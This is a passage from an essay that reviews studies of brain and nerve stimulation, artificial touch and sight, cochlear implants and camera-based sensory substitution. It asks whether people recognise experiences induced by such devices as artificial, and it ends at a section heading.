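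Some urges produced by a current do not feel like the person's own. Yong contrasts Desmurget's results with a 1991 study by Fried, in which stimulating the supplementary motor area, a region involved in self-initiated actions, also gave patients an urge to move. Those urges felt impossible to suppress and seemed to go beyond the patients' own will.

The later study *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* tested the premotor finding with a control region, the area that handles touch. Patients moved one hand while reporting on how they were doing. Stimulating either area stopped the hand, but only the premotor patients failed to realise that it had stopped. Both groups were awake during surgery and had their movement interrupted, so neither the surgery nor the interruption can explain why the premotor patients were unaware.

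Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013), in *The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, reported a more complicated feeling in two men with epilepsy. When they stimulated the anterior midcingulate cortex, towards the front of the brain's inner surface, both men felt their hearts beat harder and sensed trouble ahead, together with a determination to get through it. According to Yong (2013), in *Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger Effect*, one man said it was like driving into a storm that he had to get across, and when Parvizi asked whether the feeling was good or bad, he called it more positive. The feeling came every time they stimulated that spot, but not when they stimulated 5 millimetres away or in sham trials, in which they went through the same motions without sending any current.

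Neither man seems to have invented a real obstacle to account for his determination. The patient who mentioned a storm presented it as a comparison. AK had people and objects in front of her that she could call funny, but little in a hospital room would call for such determination. Two patients are too few to show how most people would react, but the sham trials and the repetition make this stronger evidence than Penfield's and Delgado's recollections.

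### Fear and elation during deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation can also change emotions abruptly. *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* (Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues, 2009) describes a 58-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. While surgeons were testing where to place his electrodes, a current of only 1.5 milliamperes caused sudden, severe fear. His pulse rose above 150 beats a minute, and he sweated heavily. The fear vanished within seconds of the current stopping and came back when the surgeons repeated the test without telling him, so he didn't need a warning to feel it. The report doesn't include his own explanation for the fear, so we can't tell whether he blamed the electrode.

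They put the electrodes elsewhere, and his movement improved greatly, but he became depressed. His doctors gave him antidepressants, which didn't help, and they tried changing the stimulation only after three months. When they switched it off, his tremor returned within seconds and his mood quickly improved. When they switched it on again, the depression came back. Moving the current to a slightly different spot controlled his movement without affecting his mood. His doctors had known that the device was running, but depression has many ordinary causes, and nobody had seen his begin at the moment the stimulation started.

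The opposite change, elevated mood, affects roughly 4% to 15% of Parkinson's patients who receive stimulation in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe a quiet 73-year-old man who became agitated and talkative fifteen minutes after clinicians changed his settings. He jumped up and said, "I was going to trick you!" He couldn't stop laughing, yet he denied feeling euphoric and had no insight into his impulsiveness. He still behaved impulsively at home and on a lower setting, and he grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. By his own account, part of him wanted to act this way and part of him didn't. He therefore did not fully endorse the desires he acted on, unlike Professor Plum in Pereboom's thought experiment.

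The clinicians later repeated the change on video. On a mood scale where higher scores mean a worse mood, the man's score fell from 43 to −4 as soon as they switched on one more contact on the left electrode, then rose to 46 when they restored his usual settings. He filled in the scale himself, so his own answers reflected the change in his mood. He felt ecstatic, squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner's leg, but he rated his excitement at only 5 out of 10, a point or two higher than before, which gave little indication of how he was behaving.

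### How often patients report anything

Stimulation usually produces nothing that a patient can report. Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, went through ten years of Parvizi's records at Stanford, covering 1,537 sites in 67 people with epilepsy. If a patient noticed nothing, Parvizi raised the current until he reached the safe limit. A site counted as responsive if the patient reported a change or if he could see one, such as a movement. Only 37% of sites were responsive. The share depended on the network, a set of regions whose activity tends to rise and fall together:

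| Network | Commonly associated with | Responsive sites |
|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | Touch and movement | 55% |
| Visual | Sight | 52% |
| Salience | Noticing what matters | 50% |
| Dorsal attention | Directing attention | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | Planning and control | 32% |
| Limbic | Emotion and motivation | 24% |
| Default | Memory and mind-wandering | 21% |

Stimulating the networks that handle movement and the senses often caused simple effects, such as flashes of light. Stimulating the networks at the bottom of the table caused effects less often, and those effects were more complex and varied. Someone trying to change another person's thoughts would therefore get results least often in the regions most involved in thinking, at least with electrodes of this size.

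But a patient's silence doesn't prove the current did nothing. The patients were resting, with no decision to make, so a current that would have biased a decision could easily have gone unnoticed. Effects can also come late. Beydler, Katzell and colleagues (2023), in *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*, write that two thirds of the contacts on electrodes implanted for this disorder cause no notable immediate effect. Their patient felt nothing except hot flushes, sweating and nausea at higher settings. Months later she reported that her symptoms had eased and that she felt "like myself, minus the OCD". This was one case without a sham comparison, though her symptoms worsened after another clinic changed the settings.

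Researchers often discard reports that might not be genuine. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, which covers 660 sites in 63 people, excluded any response that did not recur when researchers repeated the stimulation. This removes imagined effects but may also remove real ones. Beydler and colleagues note that laughter caused by stimulation can fade with repetition and that one stimulation may alter the effect of the next.

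### Why some patients disown an effect and others don't

The site of stimulation seems to matter most. Desmurget's patients had the same surgeons and knew the same things about the procedure, but stimulating parietal and premotor sites gave them opposite experiences. A likely reason is that the parietal cortex helps to form the intention to move and predicts what the movement will feel like. A current in the motor cortex moves the hand without any intention or prediction, so the patient notices their absence and says that the surgeon did it. When the current produces the intention itself, the patient doesn't notice anything missing. Similarly, laughter caused by a current feels foreign if it comes without amusement and normal if the patient also feels amused.

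People can accept an electrically caused effect as their own even when it starts suddenly. AK laughed as soon as the current was applied, and she still thought she was laughing because the surgeons were funny. A fast onset mainly helps people identify the cause if they know when the current started. The clinicians who filmed the man with Parkinson's could match his behaviour to the settings minute by minute, but the depressed patient's doctors took three months to make the connection.

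AK's explanation followed her gaze, so having an outside reason available clearly influenced what she said. It is less clear that the reason had to be plausible, because a wall isn't funny. Fernández-Baca Vaca and colleagues' patient also had people around her to find funny, but she reported only a vague feeling that somebody was joking. These studies didn't compare stimulation of the same site in the same patient with and without something nearby that could explain the effect.

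Knowing that stimulation is under way doesn't prevent these mistakes either. AK knew that she was there to have her brain mapped, but she still explained her amusement as her own. *Intrusive Thoughts Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation during Stereo-Electroencephalography* describes a woman who immediately blamed the current, saying that it made a word disappear from her mind and put something else in its place. A word vanishing for no reason is strange enough to make a patient think of the electrode, while amusement is an everyday feeling with many possible causes. Someone whose stimulator slightly improves their mood is therefore more likely to explain the feeling as their own, as AK did, than to attribute it to the stimulation, as Penfield's patients did.

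Patients might more easily recognize that the current caused an act or feeling if they knew exactly when it was on, but careful experiments usually withhold that information. In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, patients sat facing a camera with no researcher in view, and the researchers switched silently between real and sham stimulation. Comparing the two shows whether the current caused an effect. To find out whether knowledge changes a patient's explanation, researchers would have to stimulate the same site repeatedly, sometimes telling the patient that the current was on and sometimes not.

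Patients can usually tell when they have not been stimulated. Fox and colleagues included 116 sham stimulations, and patients reported an effect in only 11 of them, five of which came from one patient. So expectation alone explains few of the effects that patients report, although it could still shape how they describe real ones.

All of this evidence comes from a small number of people with epilepsy, tumours or Parkinson's disease, whose brains may respond unusually. The most famous reports, by Delgado and Fried, also depend on what the doctors asked. A patient who thinks nothing is making her laugh has no natural answer to "What is making you laugh?", but she can say no to "Did you notice anything?"

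### Invented reasons without an electrode

Healthy people also give false explanations when a question invites them, even without electrical stimulation. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed this in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed participants two photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps. They defended choices they hadn't made much as they defended their real ones, and some praised a feature, such as earrings, that only the woman they had rejected had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

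People may not have paid much attention to a choice between two strangers' faces, which matters little to them, but the group later got similar results with moral questions. The researchers secretly reversed some of the answers on a survey and then heard people argue for the opposite of what they had marked. In another follow-up, participants who had received the wrong photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose again. Telling people they have a preference and having them defend it can apparently help create that preference.

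These experiments weaken the idea that stimulation is uniquely dangerous because the victim will explain it away. People also explain away a card trick, even though they see it with their own eyes and have time to think. The two cases differ in how people could find out what had happened. Johansson's participants could discover the swap by looking closely at the photograph in their hands, and some did. AK could not have found out why she was laughing by studying the surgeons, however long she watched, because she needed to know when the current was on and only they could tell her.

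## Artificial touch and sight delivered by electrodes

Volunteers who receive artificial touch or sight know far more about their situation than AK did. They know that electrodes are stimulating them and usually what triggers the current, such as a robotic finger pressing on a cup. The surgical cases don't show whether people can disregard a sensation they know is artificial, but these volunteers' experience can help answer that question.

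### From a sensor to a pulse train

The somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, is laid out roughly like a map of the body. Stimulating the cells for the index finger produces a feeling in that finger, even in someone whose spinal injury keeps the finger's own signals from reaching the brain. *Neuroprosthetics*, a review of the field, traces artificial touch back to the maps that Penfield and Boldrey made of epilepsy patients' brains in 1937.

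After an amputation, the nerves in the stump usually still lead to the cortex, so surgeons can put electrodes in or around those nerves instead of in the brain. After a spinal cord injury, signals from the arm can't get past the damage, so researchers have to stimulate the cortex directly.

In the late 1990s, Ranulfo Romo and his colleagues showed that a current in the cortex can substitute for a touch. *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* describes how they trained two macaques to compare two vibrations on a fingertip. When they replaced the first vibration, or both, with pulses of current in the somatosensory cortex, the monkeys could still make the comparison.

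An artificial hand has to convert touch into current continuously. It sends a pulse train, a series of brief pulses with a certain strength (amplitude) and a certain number of pulses per second (frequency). The simplest rule raises the amplitude in proportion to the force on a sensor:

A = A_min + (A_max − A_min) × (F − F_min) / (F_max − F_min)

Here F is the sensor's reading, F_min and F_max are the lightest and strongest forces the system signals, and A_min and A_max are the weakest and strongest currents it delivers. If the currents run from 20 to 80 microamperes, a force halfway between the limits gives 50 microamperes. As the hand tightens its grip, the user feels a stronger touch.

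Engineers choose every part of this rule. The same software could make the user feel a firm grip while the robotic hand was empty, and she would have to look at the hand to know that the feeling was false.

### What place, strength and frequency change

In 2016, Sharlene Flesher and her colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh reported what such stimulation felt like to a man whose spinal cord had been injured ten years earlier. They had placed two small arrays of electrodes in the part of his somatosensory cortex that serves the hand. He felt the stimulation in the fingers and palm of his paralysed hand, and the location depended on which electrode was used. Some sensations, such as touch and pressure, were fairly natural, while vibration and tingling were less so.

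Hughes, Flesher and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of microstimulation frequency in human somatosensory cortex*, then tested how each setting changed what he felt. They asked him to rate the strength of each sensation on a scale of his own choosing. A stronger current or a longer train of pulses made the sensation stronger on every electrode they tried. They expected a higher frequency to do the same, because it does when researchers stimulate nerves in the arm, and because animals can detect weaker currents when the pulses come faster.

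In one participant, changing the pulse frequency between 20 and 300 pulses per second reliably changed the strength of the sensation on 20 of the 29 electrodes tested. The sensation was strongest near the top of the range on eight of these, in the middle on seven and near the bottom on five. A second participant showed the same kind of split. Frequency also affected the quality of the sensation, with some electrodes producing pressure or tapping at 20 pulses per second and others producing buzzing or something sharp at 100. Neighbouring electrodes tended to behave alike, which suggests that the differences reflect how the cortex is organised.

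The animal result did hold for very weak currents. When Hughes and colleagues set the current close to the perceptual threshold and asked the man which of two intervals contained the stimulation, he was right 80% of the time at 300 pulses per second and 72% at 100. At 20 pulses per second he was right 42% of the time, no better than guessing. A current that someone can feel may therefore go unnoticed if a designer slows the pulses. Hughes and colleagues didn't test whether the pulses he missed affected him in any other way.

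The same setting can feel different on two electrodes, so researchers can't work out the sensation from the settings and have to ask the person what she feels. The question can shape the answer, as with the surgeons who asked their patients what was so funny. *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person asked how much pressure she felt may translate a "hard" sensation into high pressure, though she would never have used the word "pressure" herself.

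### A robotic hand that its user can feel

Performance on a task is a better check on artificial touch than a person's descriptions of it. The Pittsburgh researchers tested the same man with a robotic arm that he controlled through electrodes in his motor cortex. He had practised with the arm for about two years, relying on sight alone for most of that time. The system now both read from his brain and wrote to it, so when the robotic index finger pressed on something, he felt it in his own index finger, and when the robotic middle finger did, he felt it in his other fingers.

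In a standard clinical test, the participant had to pick up eight objects and put each on a platform as fast as he could, and pour water from one cup into another. He did the test in four sessions with artificial touch, then in four without it.

| Measure | With artificial touch | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for a successful attempt | 10.2 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Median time spent grasping the object | 4.6 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
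| Attempts completed at a normal speed (under 5 seconds), out of 108 | 15 | 1 |
| Median score, out of 27 | 21 | 17 |

He saved time mostly while grasping the object. Without touch, he could see the hand reach the object but took a long time to settle it into a position he trusted. With touch, he could feel the moment of contact. But he did not complete more attempts than before. In another task, he moved an object across a table as often as possible in two minutes, and his gain was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also tested his control of the arm every day without stimulation, and it was slightly worse on the days with touch, so better decoding of his intentions doesn't explain the improvement.

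The study had one participant, and he could tell whether he had artificial touch. When he did, he also reached for objects about a quarter faster, even though the hand had not yet touched anything. The researchers think he was more confident because he knew he would feel the contact. He knew the touch was artificial but didn't distrust it, and he had no reason to, since it had been accurate.

He also benefited immediately because the feeling came in the correct finger at the right moment, whereas users of tactile displays worn on the skin have to learn what each signal means.

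### Edges, movement and an imaginary cat

Natural touch conveys much more than the location and force of contact. Some cells in the somatosensory cortex respond to edges at a particular angle, others to curves, and others to movement across the skin in one direction. *Biological and bionic hands* suggested using such cells to produce richer sensations. Valle, Alamri and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile edges and motion via patterned microstimulation of the human somatosensory cortex*, produced sensations of edges and movement by combining ordinary electrodes.

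The sensation from each electrode seems to come from a particular patch of skin. Valle and colleagues report in a 2024 preprint that when they simultaneously stimulated three electrodes whose patches lay in a line, both participants said, without prompting, that they felt an edge. In later tests, the participants had to say whether the patches ran along the finger, ran across it or formed no line. One was right 85% of the time and the other 65%, compared with 33% for guessing.

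To create a sensation of movement, the researchers stimulated neighbouring electrodes one after another, for half a second each. One participant described it as "something moving on my fingertip". The participants identified the correct direction out of four on 76% and 78% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. Pulse trains that overlapped felt instead like a single event in two places, and trains more than half a second apart felt like two taps. The timing limits are almost the same for real taps on the skin.

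The current jumped from one fixed point to another, but the participants felt a continuous path, much as someone watching bulbs flash in sequence along a sign sees a single moving light. Artificial touch is therefore subject to at least one of the illusions of ordinary perception.

Verbaarschot and colleagues let three men with tetraplegia control the stimulation of their own brains. The men saw pictures of a cat, an apple, a key, a towel and a piece of toast on a tablet. When a man stroked a picture with his left hand, which he could still partly use, electrodes in his brain produced a sensation moving across his right hand. He could change the amplitude, the frequency, the extra burst when contact began and ended, and the overlap between neighbouring electrodes. He did not know which control did what, so he adjusted them until the sensation matched the picture.

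One man described "very light touch, just like petting a cat", with smooth silkiness on his fingertips and some warmth. Another said he had found the perfect apple. Later the researchers replayed the sensations without the pictures and asked the men to name the object. Two of them were right 36% and 37% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing but low for such vivid experiences. The third, who had spent much less time adjusting the controls, was right 22% of the time. When the researchers repeated the test three to seventeen weeks later, none of the men did better than chance.

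The men's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The third man rated himself 85% satisfied with his sensations, and he and one of the others were 92% to 100% sure of their answers in the replay test whether they were right or wrong. The pictures must have contributed to the feeling of touching a cat. To measure how much, the researchers asked the men to rate the qualities of each sensation with and without a picture. Only the third man's ratings changed. When he saw a picture, they moved closer to what people with normal touch expect the object to feel like.

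Three men was a large group for this field, because at the time only about seven people in the world had implants that could both record from the cortex and stimulate its touch areas.

### Whether knowing helps

All of these participants knew that the sensations were artificial, and the men with the tablet knew that they were touching glass, but they all still felt the sensations. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads pointing inwards or outwards make two equal lines look unequal, even to people who know that the lines are equal.

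In *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999), the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn took such cases as evidence that what we know can't change the early stages of seeing. He allowed that we can direct our attention before these stages begin and decide afterwards what to make of the result. If he is right and touch works similarly, a person who can't stop feeling an artificial tap can still turn her attention elsewhere.

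Many experiments since then have seemed to show that he was wrong. Some researchers reported, for example, that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016), Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that none of this evidence was convincing. Participants may have guessed what the experimenter wanted to hear, for instance. When other researchers told people that the backpack held equipment for measuring their muscles, the effect disappeared.

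Firestone and Scholl also tested an earlier finding that people holding a long rod across their bodies judged an opening to be narrower, as if the difficulty of getting through made it look narrower. If the rod really had this effect, it would also make a second opening look narrower, and people adjusting the second to match the first would get it right because the two distortions would cancel. Participants still set the second opening too narrow, so the rod must have changed their answers rather than how the openings looked.

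Their opponents cite experiments like one by Thorsten Hansen and colleagues (2006), who asked people to adjust a picture of a banana until it looked grey. People made it slightly blue, apparently because a truly grey banana still looked a little yellow to them. This suggests that experience affects perception. But the effect comes from a lifetime of seeing yellow bananas, and it persisted even though people knew they were supposed to be looking at a grey one. Both sides can therefore agree that simply learning the truth about a percept usually doesn't make it go away.

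Firestone and Scholl's distinction also applies to the third man with the tablet. The picture of the apple may have changed what he felt, or only how he filled in the form, and we can't tell which from his ratings. None of the touch studies compared the same stimulation in people who knew it was artificial and people who didn't. The argument that knowledge leaves an artificial sensation intact therefore rests on the illusions and on what fully informed participants reported.

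### How much weight an artificial signal gets

A person can feel something and still give it little weight. People do this constantly when two senses disagree, and a simple formula describes how. Suppose that sight gives an estimate x_v of an object's width and touch gives an estimate x_t, and that their random errors have standard deviations σ_v and σ_t. The best way to combine them is to weight each by its reliability, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

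estimate = w_v x_v + w_t x_t, where w_v = (1/σ_v²) / (1/σ_v² + 1/σ_t²) and w_t = 1 − w_v

Suppose the user of a robotic hand is holding a box 50 millimetres wide. Sight gives an estimate of 50 millimetres with a standard deviation of 2, and artificial touch gives 56 with a standard deviation of 4. The reliabilities are 1/4 and 1/16, so sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 56 = 51.2 millimetres. The combined standard deviation is about 1.8, lower than for either sense alone. If the room gets darker and the standard deviation for sight rises to 8, the weights swap and the estimate becomes 54.8 millimetres.

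Marc Ernst and Martin Banks showed in 2002 that people's weighting of sight and touch is close to statistically optimal when they judge the height of a ridge. As the researchers made the picture noisier, people relied more on their fingers. This weighting doesn't seem to require a deliberate decision.

Maria Dadarlat, Joseph O'Doherty and Philip Sabes (2015) found the same pattern with an artificial signal in monkeys. The animals had to reach for a target they could not see. Moving dots on a screen showed which way and how far to move, and pulses in the somatosensory cortex carried the same information in an arbitrary code. The monkeys could not interpret the pulses at first, but they learned the code because it matched the dots. Eventually they could reach accurately using the pulses alone. When they had both signals, they combined them in the way that minimises error.

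Risso, Valle and colleagues (2019) found an equivalent result in a human, though they tested only one person, an amputee whose prosthetic hand stimulated the nerves in the stump. When this person judged an object's size from artificial touch and blurred vision together, the judgments also fitted the formula. Verbaarschot's third participant did something loosely similar, relying on the picture when his sensations were indistinct, while the other two did not.

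Artificial signals can also influence judgments about real things. *Biological and bionic hands* cites an experiment in which William Newsome and his colleagues showed monkeys a screen of moving dots, only some of which moved in the same direction. While the monkeys watched, the researchers stimulated cells in the visual cortex that respond to movement in one direction. The monkeys then chose that direction more often, as if more of the dots had been moving that way. The stimulation had the most effect when the dots' direction was hard to tell.

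The formula weights a signal by its reliability, which here means consistency, so a signal can be wrong and still get a large weight. In the example, the artificial touch is always 6 millimetres too high. This makes the user's estimate wrong by only 1.2 millimetres in good light, but by 4.8 in the dark. A device that had been accurate for months could start to send a steady false signal, and the user would still give it the same weight. The false signal would have to stay fairly close to the truth, though, because people stop combining two senses when the gap between them gets large enough.

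The user's best protection is to get other evidence, by turning on the light or looking more closely. This works even if she can't consciously give the touch less weight. Checking by eye may also be easier than telling two touches apart. Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002) found that people lose access to the separate cues when they combine two cues within vision, but not when they combine sight with touch. Someone who still had normal feeling in a hand might therefore find it hard to tell real touch from artificial touch in the same finger, although nobody seems to have tested this.

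### Phosphenes and Neuralink's Blindsight

Electrodes can produce sight as well as touch, but so far only in a very limited form. In 1968, Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin reported implanting electrodes on the surface of a blind woman's visual cortex. Stimulating one electrode made her see a phosphene, a small spot of light, in a particular part of her visual field. The spots moved when she moved her eyes. This is a problem for any device that takes its pictures from a camera, because the camera doesn't move with the eyes.

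Michael Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) found that sighted and blind participants recognised a letter when the researchers stimulated electrodes in sequence to trace its shape, as one might trace it on someone's palm. Researchers had hoped that stimulating many electrodes at once would also produce a shape, but the participants saw only separate spots of light, called phosphenes. For touch, stimulating three electrodes at once was enough to produce the sensation of an edge. Phosphenes can also carry simple messages if sender and receiver agree on what a flash means.

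Neuralink wants to go much further with Blindsight, an implant that would turn a camera's pictures of the person's surroundings into pulses in the visual cortex. On 3 December 2026, Elon Musk announced that the first one was coming "soon", according to Realitatea's *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026). He had already said in March 2025 that a person would receive Blindsight by the end of that year, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. No one has yet received it, and Neuralink has published results only from monkeys. O'Doherty, who worked on the monkey study of learned feedback and is now an engineer at Neuralink, reported on one animal's responses to the implant at a conference in June 2025.

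A monkey can show that it has seen something, for example by looking towards it, but it can't describe what it saw. Blindsight's monkeys could look in the right direction without anyone knowing whether they saw a dot, a blur or a shape. This limit has already misled touch researchers, who expected faster pulses always to feel stronger because monkeys detected them more easily. The first people they asked said this wasn't always so.

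Musk also says that Blindsight will work for people who have never seen. The blind volunteers in the phosphene studies had mostly lost their sight later in life, after their visual cortex had developed with normal input, so their results are weak evidence about people born blind. The FDA gave Blindsight a "Breakthrough Device" designation in September 2024, which speeds up review but is not approval (IBTimes UK, *'Superhuman Capabilities'*). Artificial sight is closer for people whose eyes still have some function. The start-up Science Corp received approval in July 2026 to sell an eye implant in Europe, according to *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026).

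If Blindsight works, software will have to decide what its user sees, because an ordinary camera image holds far more detail than a few hundred or even a few thousand spots could show. It would have to pick out what matters, perhaps the outline of a door or a face. Musk has also talked about adding infrared and ultraviolet. The user would have no other view of the scene to check the software's choices against, whereas the man with the robotic arm could always look at his hand.

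### Cochlear implants

People with cochlear implants have lived with this kind of selection for decades. The implant is by far the most widely used device that writes sensations into the nervous system, and it stimulates a nerve instead of the brain. A microphone behind the ear picks up sound, and a processor worn outside the head divides it into frequency bands. A coil sends the result through the skin to electrodes in the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear. Each band drives one electrode, and because the cochlea is laid out by pitch, stimulating different places produces higher or lower sounds.

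A cochlea has thousands of sensory cells, but an implant has at most about two dozen electrodes, so the processor has to leave out much of the detail in a sound. One common method measures the energy in each frequency band many times a second and stimulates only the electrodes for the strongest bands, perhaps 8 of 20. This usually keeps the parts of a sound that matter most for understanding speech. Many processors also reduce background noise, and some analyse the surroundings and switch automatically to a programme for speech, noise or music.

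Voices often sound strange or mechanical to new users, but most come to understand speech much better over months of practice. Knowing that they are hearing through a machine doesn't take the sound away for them, either. They have little reason to discount it, since it is usually accurate and often the only sound they have.

A user can stop the stimulation by lifting the processor off her head, which leaves her in silence if she has no natural hearing. Many people do this every night. Being able to remove the processor gives her much more control than she would have over a stimulator deep in the brain that only a clinic can reprogram.

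It helps her less with sounds the processor leaves out. She can object to a voice that sounds wrong, but if the noise reduction has suppressed a quiet remark from someone behind her, she hears nothing to object to. She could discover the omission by switching to another programme and asking the person to repeat the remark, but she would first have to suspect that someone had spoken.

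## Cameras that blind people feel or hear: sensory substitution

Blind people can also receive pictures from a camera without electrodes in the brain, using a sensory substitution device that turns the pictures into touch or sound. A beginner feels a buzz on the skin or hears a noise in headphones, but a trained user may react to what the camera is pointing at without thinking about the sensation. These devices help to show whether an influence is hard to resist because it takes an unusual route into the brain or because the person no longer has to work out what it means.

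### A television camera and a dental chair

In the late 1960s, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues in San Francisco put 400 small vibrating pins into the back of a dental chair. They announced the system in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (*Nature*, 1969). The user sat in the chair and aimed a television camera with a zoom lens. Electronics divided the camera's picture into a grid of 20 by 20 points, and each pin vibrated when its point was bright. A white circle on a dark background produced a round patch of vibration on the user's back. The grid of pins was about 25 centimetres across. Each pin could only be on or off, so the system conveyed no shades of grey.

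White, Saunders and colleagues (1970), in *Seeing with the skin*, tested 30 blind people, most of them blind from birth, and more than 50 sighted people. Beginners could follow a moving stripe almost immediately. The most experienced blind users, who had each spent over 40 hours in the chair, learned to recognise about 25 objects, including a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. A new object could take them 15 minutes to identify, but by its fifth appearance they often needed only 10 seconds. They could describe how several objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. The camera pointed down at the table, so objects farther back appeared higher in the picture, and users learned to treat height as a sign of distance.

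To find out how much the skin limited performance, the researchers showed sighted people the same 400 points on a screen. Both groups judged which way a checkerboard was tilted. The blind users were right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds on average, compared with 97% and 2.8 seconds for the sighted viewers. Some of the delay came from the two wheels that users turned to move the camera. On a simpler task, telling vertical lines from horizontal ones, the two groups together made one mistake in 480 trials.

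### Why users moved the camera themselves

When the camera stayed still and people got no feedback, they were close to guessing whether a shape was a circle, a square or a triangle, even after 60 trials. When the researchers corrected their mistakes, accuracy rose to 60% after 54 trials. When people could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they were right every time in the last 18 of 54 trials, usually within a second.

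Moving the camera also changed where users felt the shapes to be. They described feelings on their backs when the camera was still, and objects in front of them when they moved it. Researchers call this distal attribution, the feeling that a signal comes from something out in the world and not from where it touches the body.

White and colleagues suggested that this feeling arises when the signal changes in step with the user's own movements. If she turns the camera to the left, the image of a cup slides predictably across her back, and it slides back when she turns the camera back. A vibration that didn't change with her movements would seem to come from the chair or from her own body. When she moves the camera herself, she also knows where it is pointing, which she needs to know to work out where the cup is. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it compared a camera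 that the user moved with one that nobody moved. A fairer test would have included a camera that someone else moved in the same way. Movement wasn't always necessary, since experienced users could judge the direction of lines with the camera still.

Distal attribution, the feeling that a sensation comes from an object out in the world rather than from the skin, probably takes time to develop. According to *The Unfolding Space Glove*, a paper on a glove that conveys the positions of objects through the hand, the early reports of this feeling came from people with 20 to 40 hours of training, and in one case 150. People who wore the glove for only two hours did not clearly describe it.

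The most quoted description comes from Guarniero, a philosophy student who wrote in 1974 that he became less and less aware of the pins on his skin. He described objects as having a top and bottom, and a left and right, "but no depth". Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, object that philosophers have relied too much on this one statement, since a philosophy student is hardly a naive participant. His account also seems to conflict with White and colleagues' claim that users organised the vibrations in three dimensions.

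### The users who ducked

White and colleagues added that users sitting in the dental chair had sometimes "given startled ducks of the head" when a sudden turn of the zoom lever enlarged the image. A quickly growing image usually means that something is approaching. If the users were dodging an object, they had learned to interpret the vibrations so automatically that they reacted before they could remember where they were.

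The evidence for this is one sentence. White and colleagues don't say how many people ducked, how often, or whether the person who ducked had turned the lever himself. They also report no comparison that would rule out a simpler explanation. Enlarging the image switches on many pins at once, and a sudden burst of vibration in the back could startle anyone. They could have tested this by suddenly switching on the same number of pins in random places. If users had ducked just as often, the ducking would have had nothing to do with an approaching object.

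The more interesting explanation is plausible because the users had learned that an object's image gets bigger as the object comes closer. One of them, a blind psychologist, had taught this rule to students for years and was astonished to feel it happen on his own back. But White and colleagues go too far when they call the ducking a clear example of three-dimensional perception through the skin. Deroy and Auvray similarly object that claims of distal attribution in general rest mostly on what users say and still need careful testing.

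### Pictures as sound and on the tongue

Later devices are small enough to wear. The vOICe, software by the engineer Peter Meijer, turns the camera's picture into sound. It scans each picture from left to right, normally in one second. Higher points produce a higher pitch and brighter points a louder sound, so a bright line sloping up to the right becomes a rising tone. The tongue display, which Bach-y-Rita developed with Kurt Kaczmarek, presents the picture as a pattern of weak currents on the tongue. Its commercial version, BrainPort, has a grid of 20 by 20 electrodes, according to Seeing with Sound, the website about the vOICe. Users feel the currents as touch, so the display still works through an ordinary sense.

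Researchers use an eye chart on which the letter E points in one of four directions to measure how much detail users can make out. An acuity of 20/400 means a person must be within 20 feet to make out a letter that someone with normal sight can make out at 400 feet. Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi (2012) tested the vOICe in *‘Visual’ Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*. Haigh, Brown and colleagues (2013) summarise two earlier tests of the tongue display in *How well do you see what you hear?*

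| Device | Participants | Training | Acuity | Correct answers required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongue display, 12 × 12 electrodes | Blind and sighted beginners | None at first, then 9 hours for two people | 20/860, then 20/430 for those two | Nearly all |
| Tongue display, 10 × 10 electrodes | Blind and sighted people | A period of training | 20/1800 to 20/8400 | 70% |
| The vOICe | Nine blind people | 32.5 to 101 hours, 73 on average | 20/200 to 20/600 | 60% |

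Five of the nine vOICe users did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness, by the easiest standard in the table. They spent about nine seconds on each letter, which appeared alone in a still picture, and someone crossing a street would need to be much faster.

The number of points in the picture limits acuity, whatever the user's skill. A person with normal sight can recognise a letter that spans 5 minutes of arc, or a twelfth of a degree. If a camera's 60-degree view is 176 points wide, each point covers about a third of a degree. A letter has to be two or three points wide, so it must span roughly 0.7 to 1 degree. That is 8 to 12 times the normal limit, so the best possible acuity is about 20/160 to 20/240. The same calculation for the 12-point tongue display and its 54-degree camera gives 20/2160. The beginners' score of 20/860 was better than this limit,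 so Haigh and colleagues suspect it overstates what the device can convey.

### Seeing, feeling or reading

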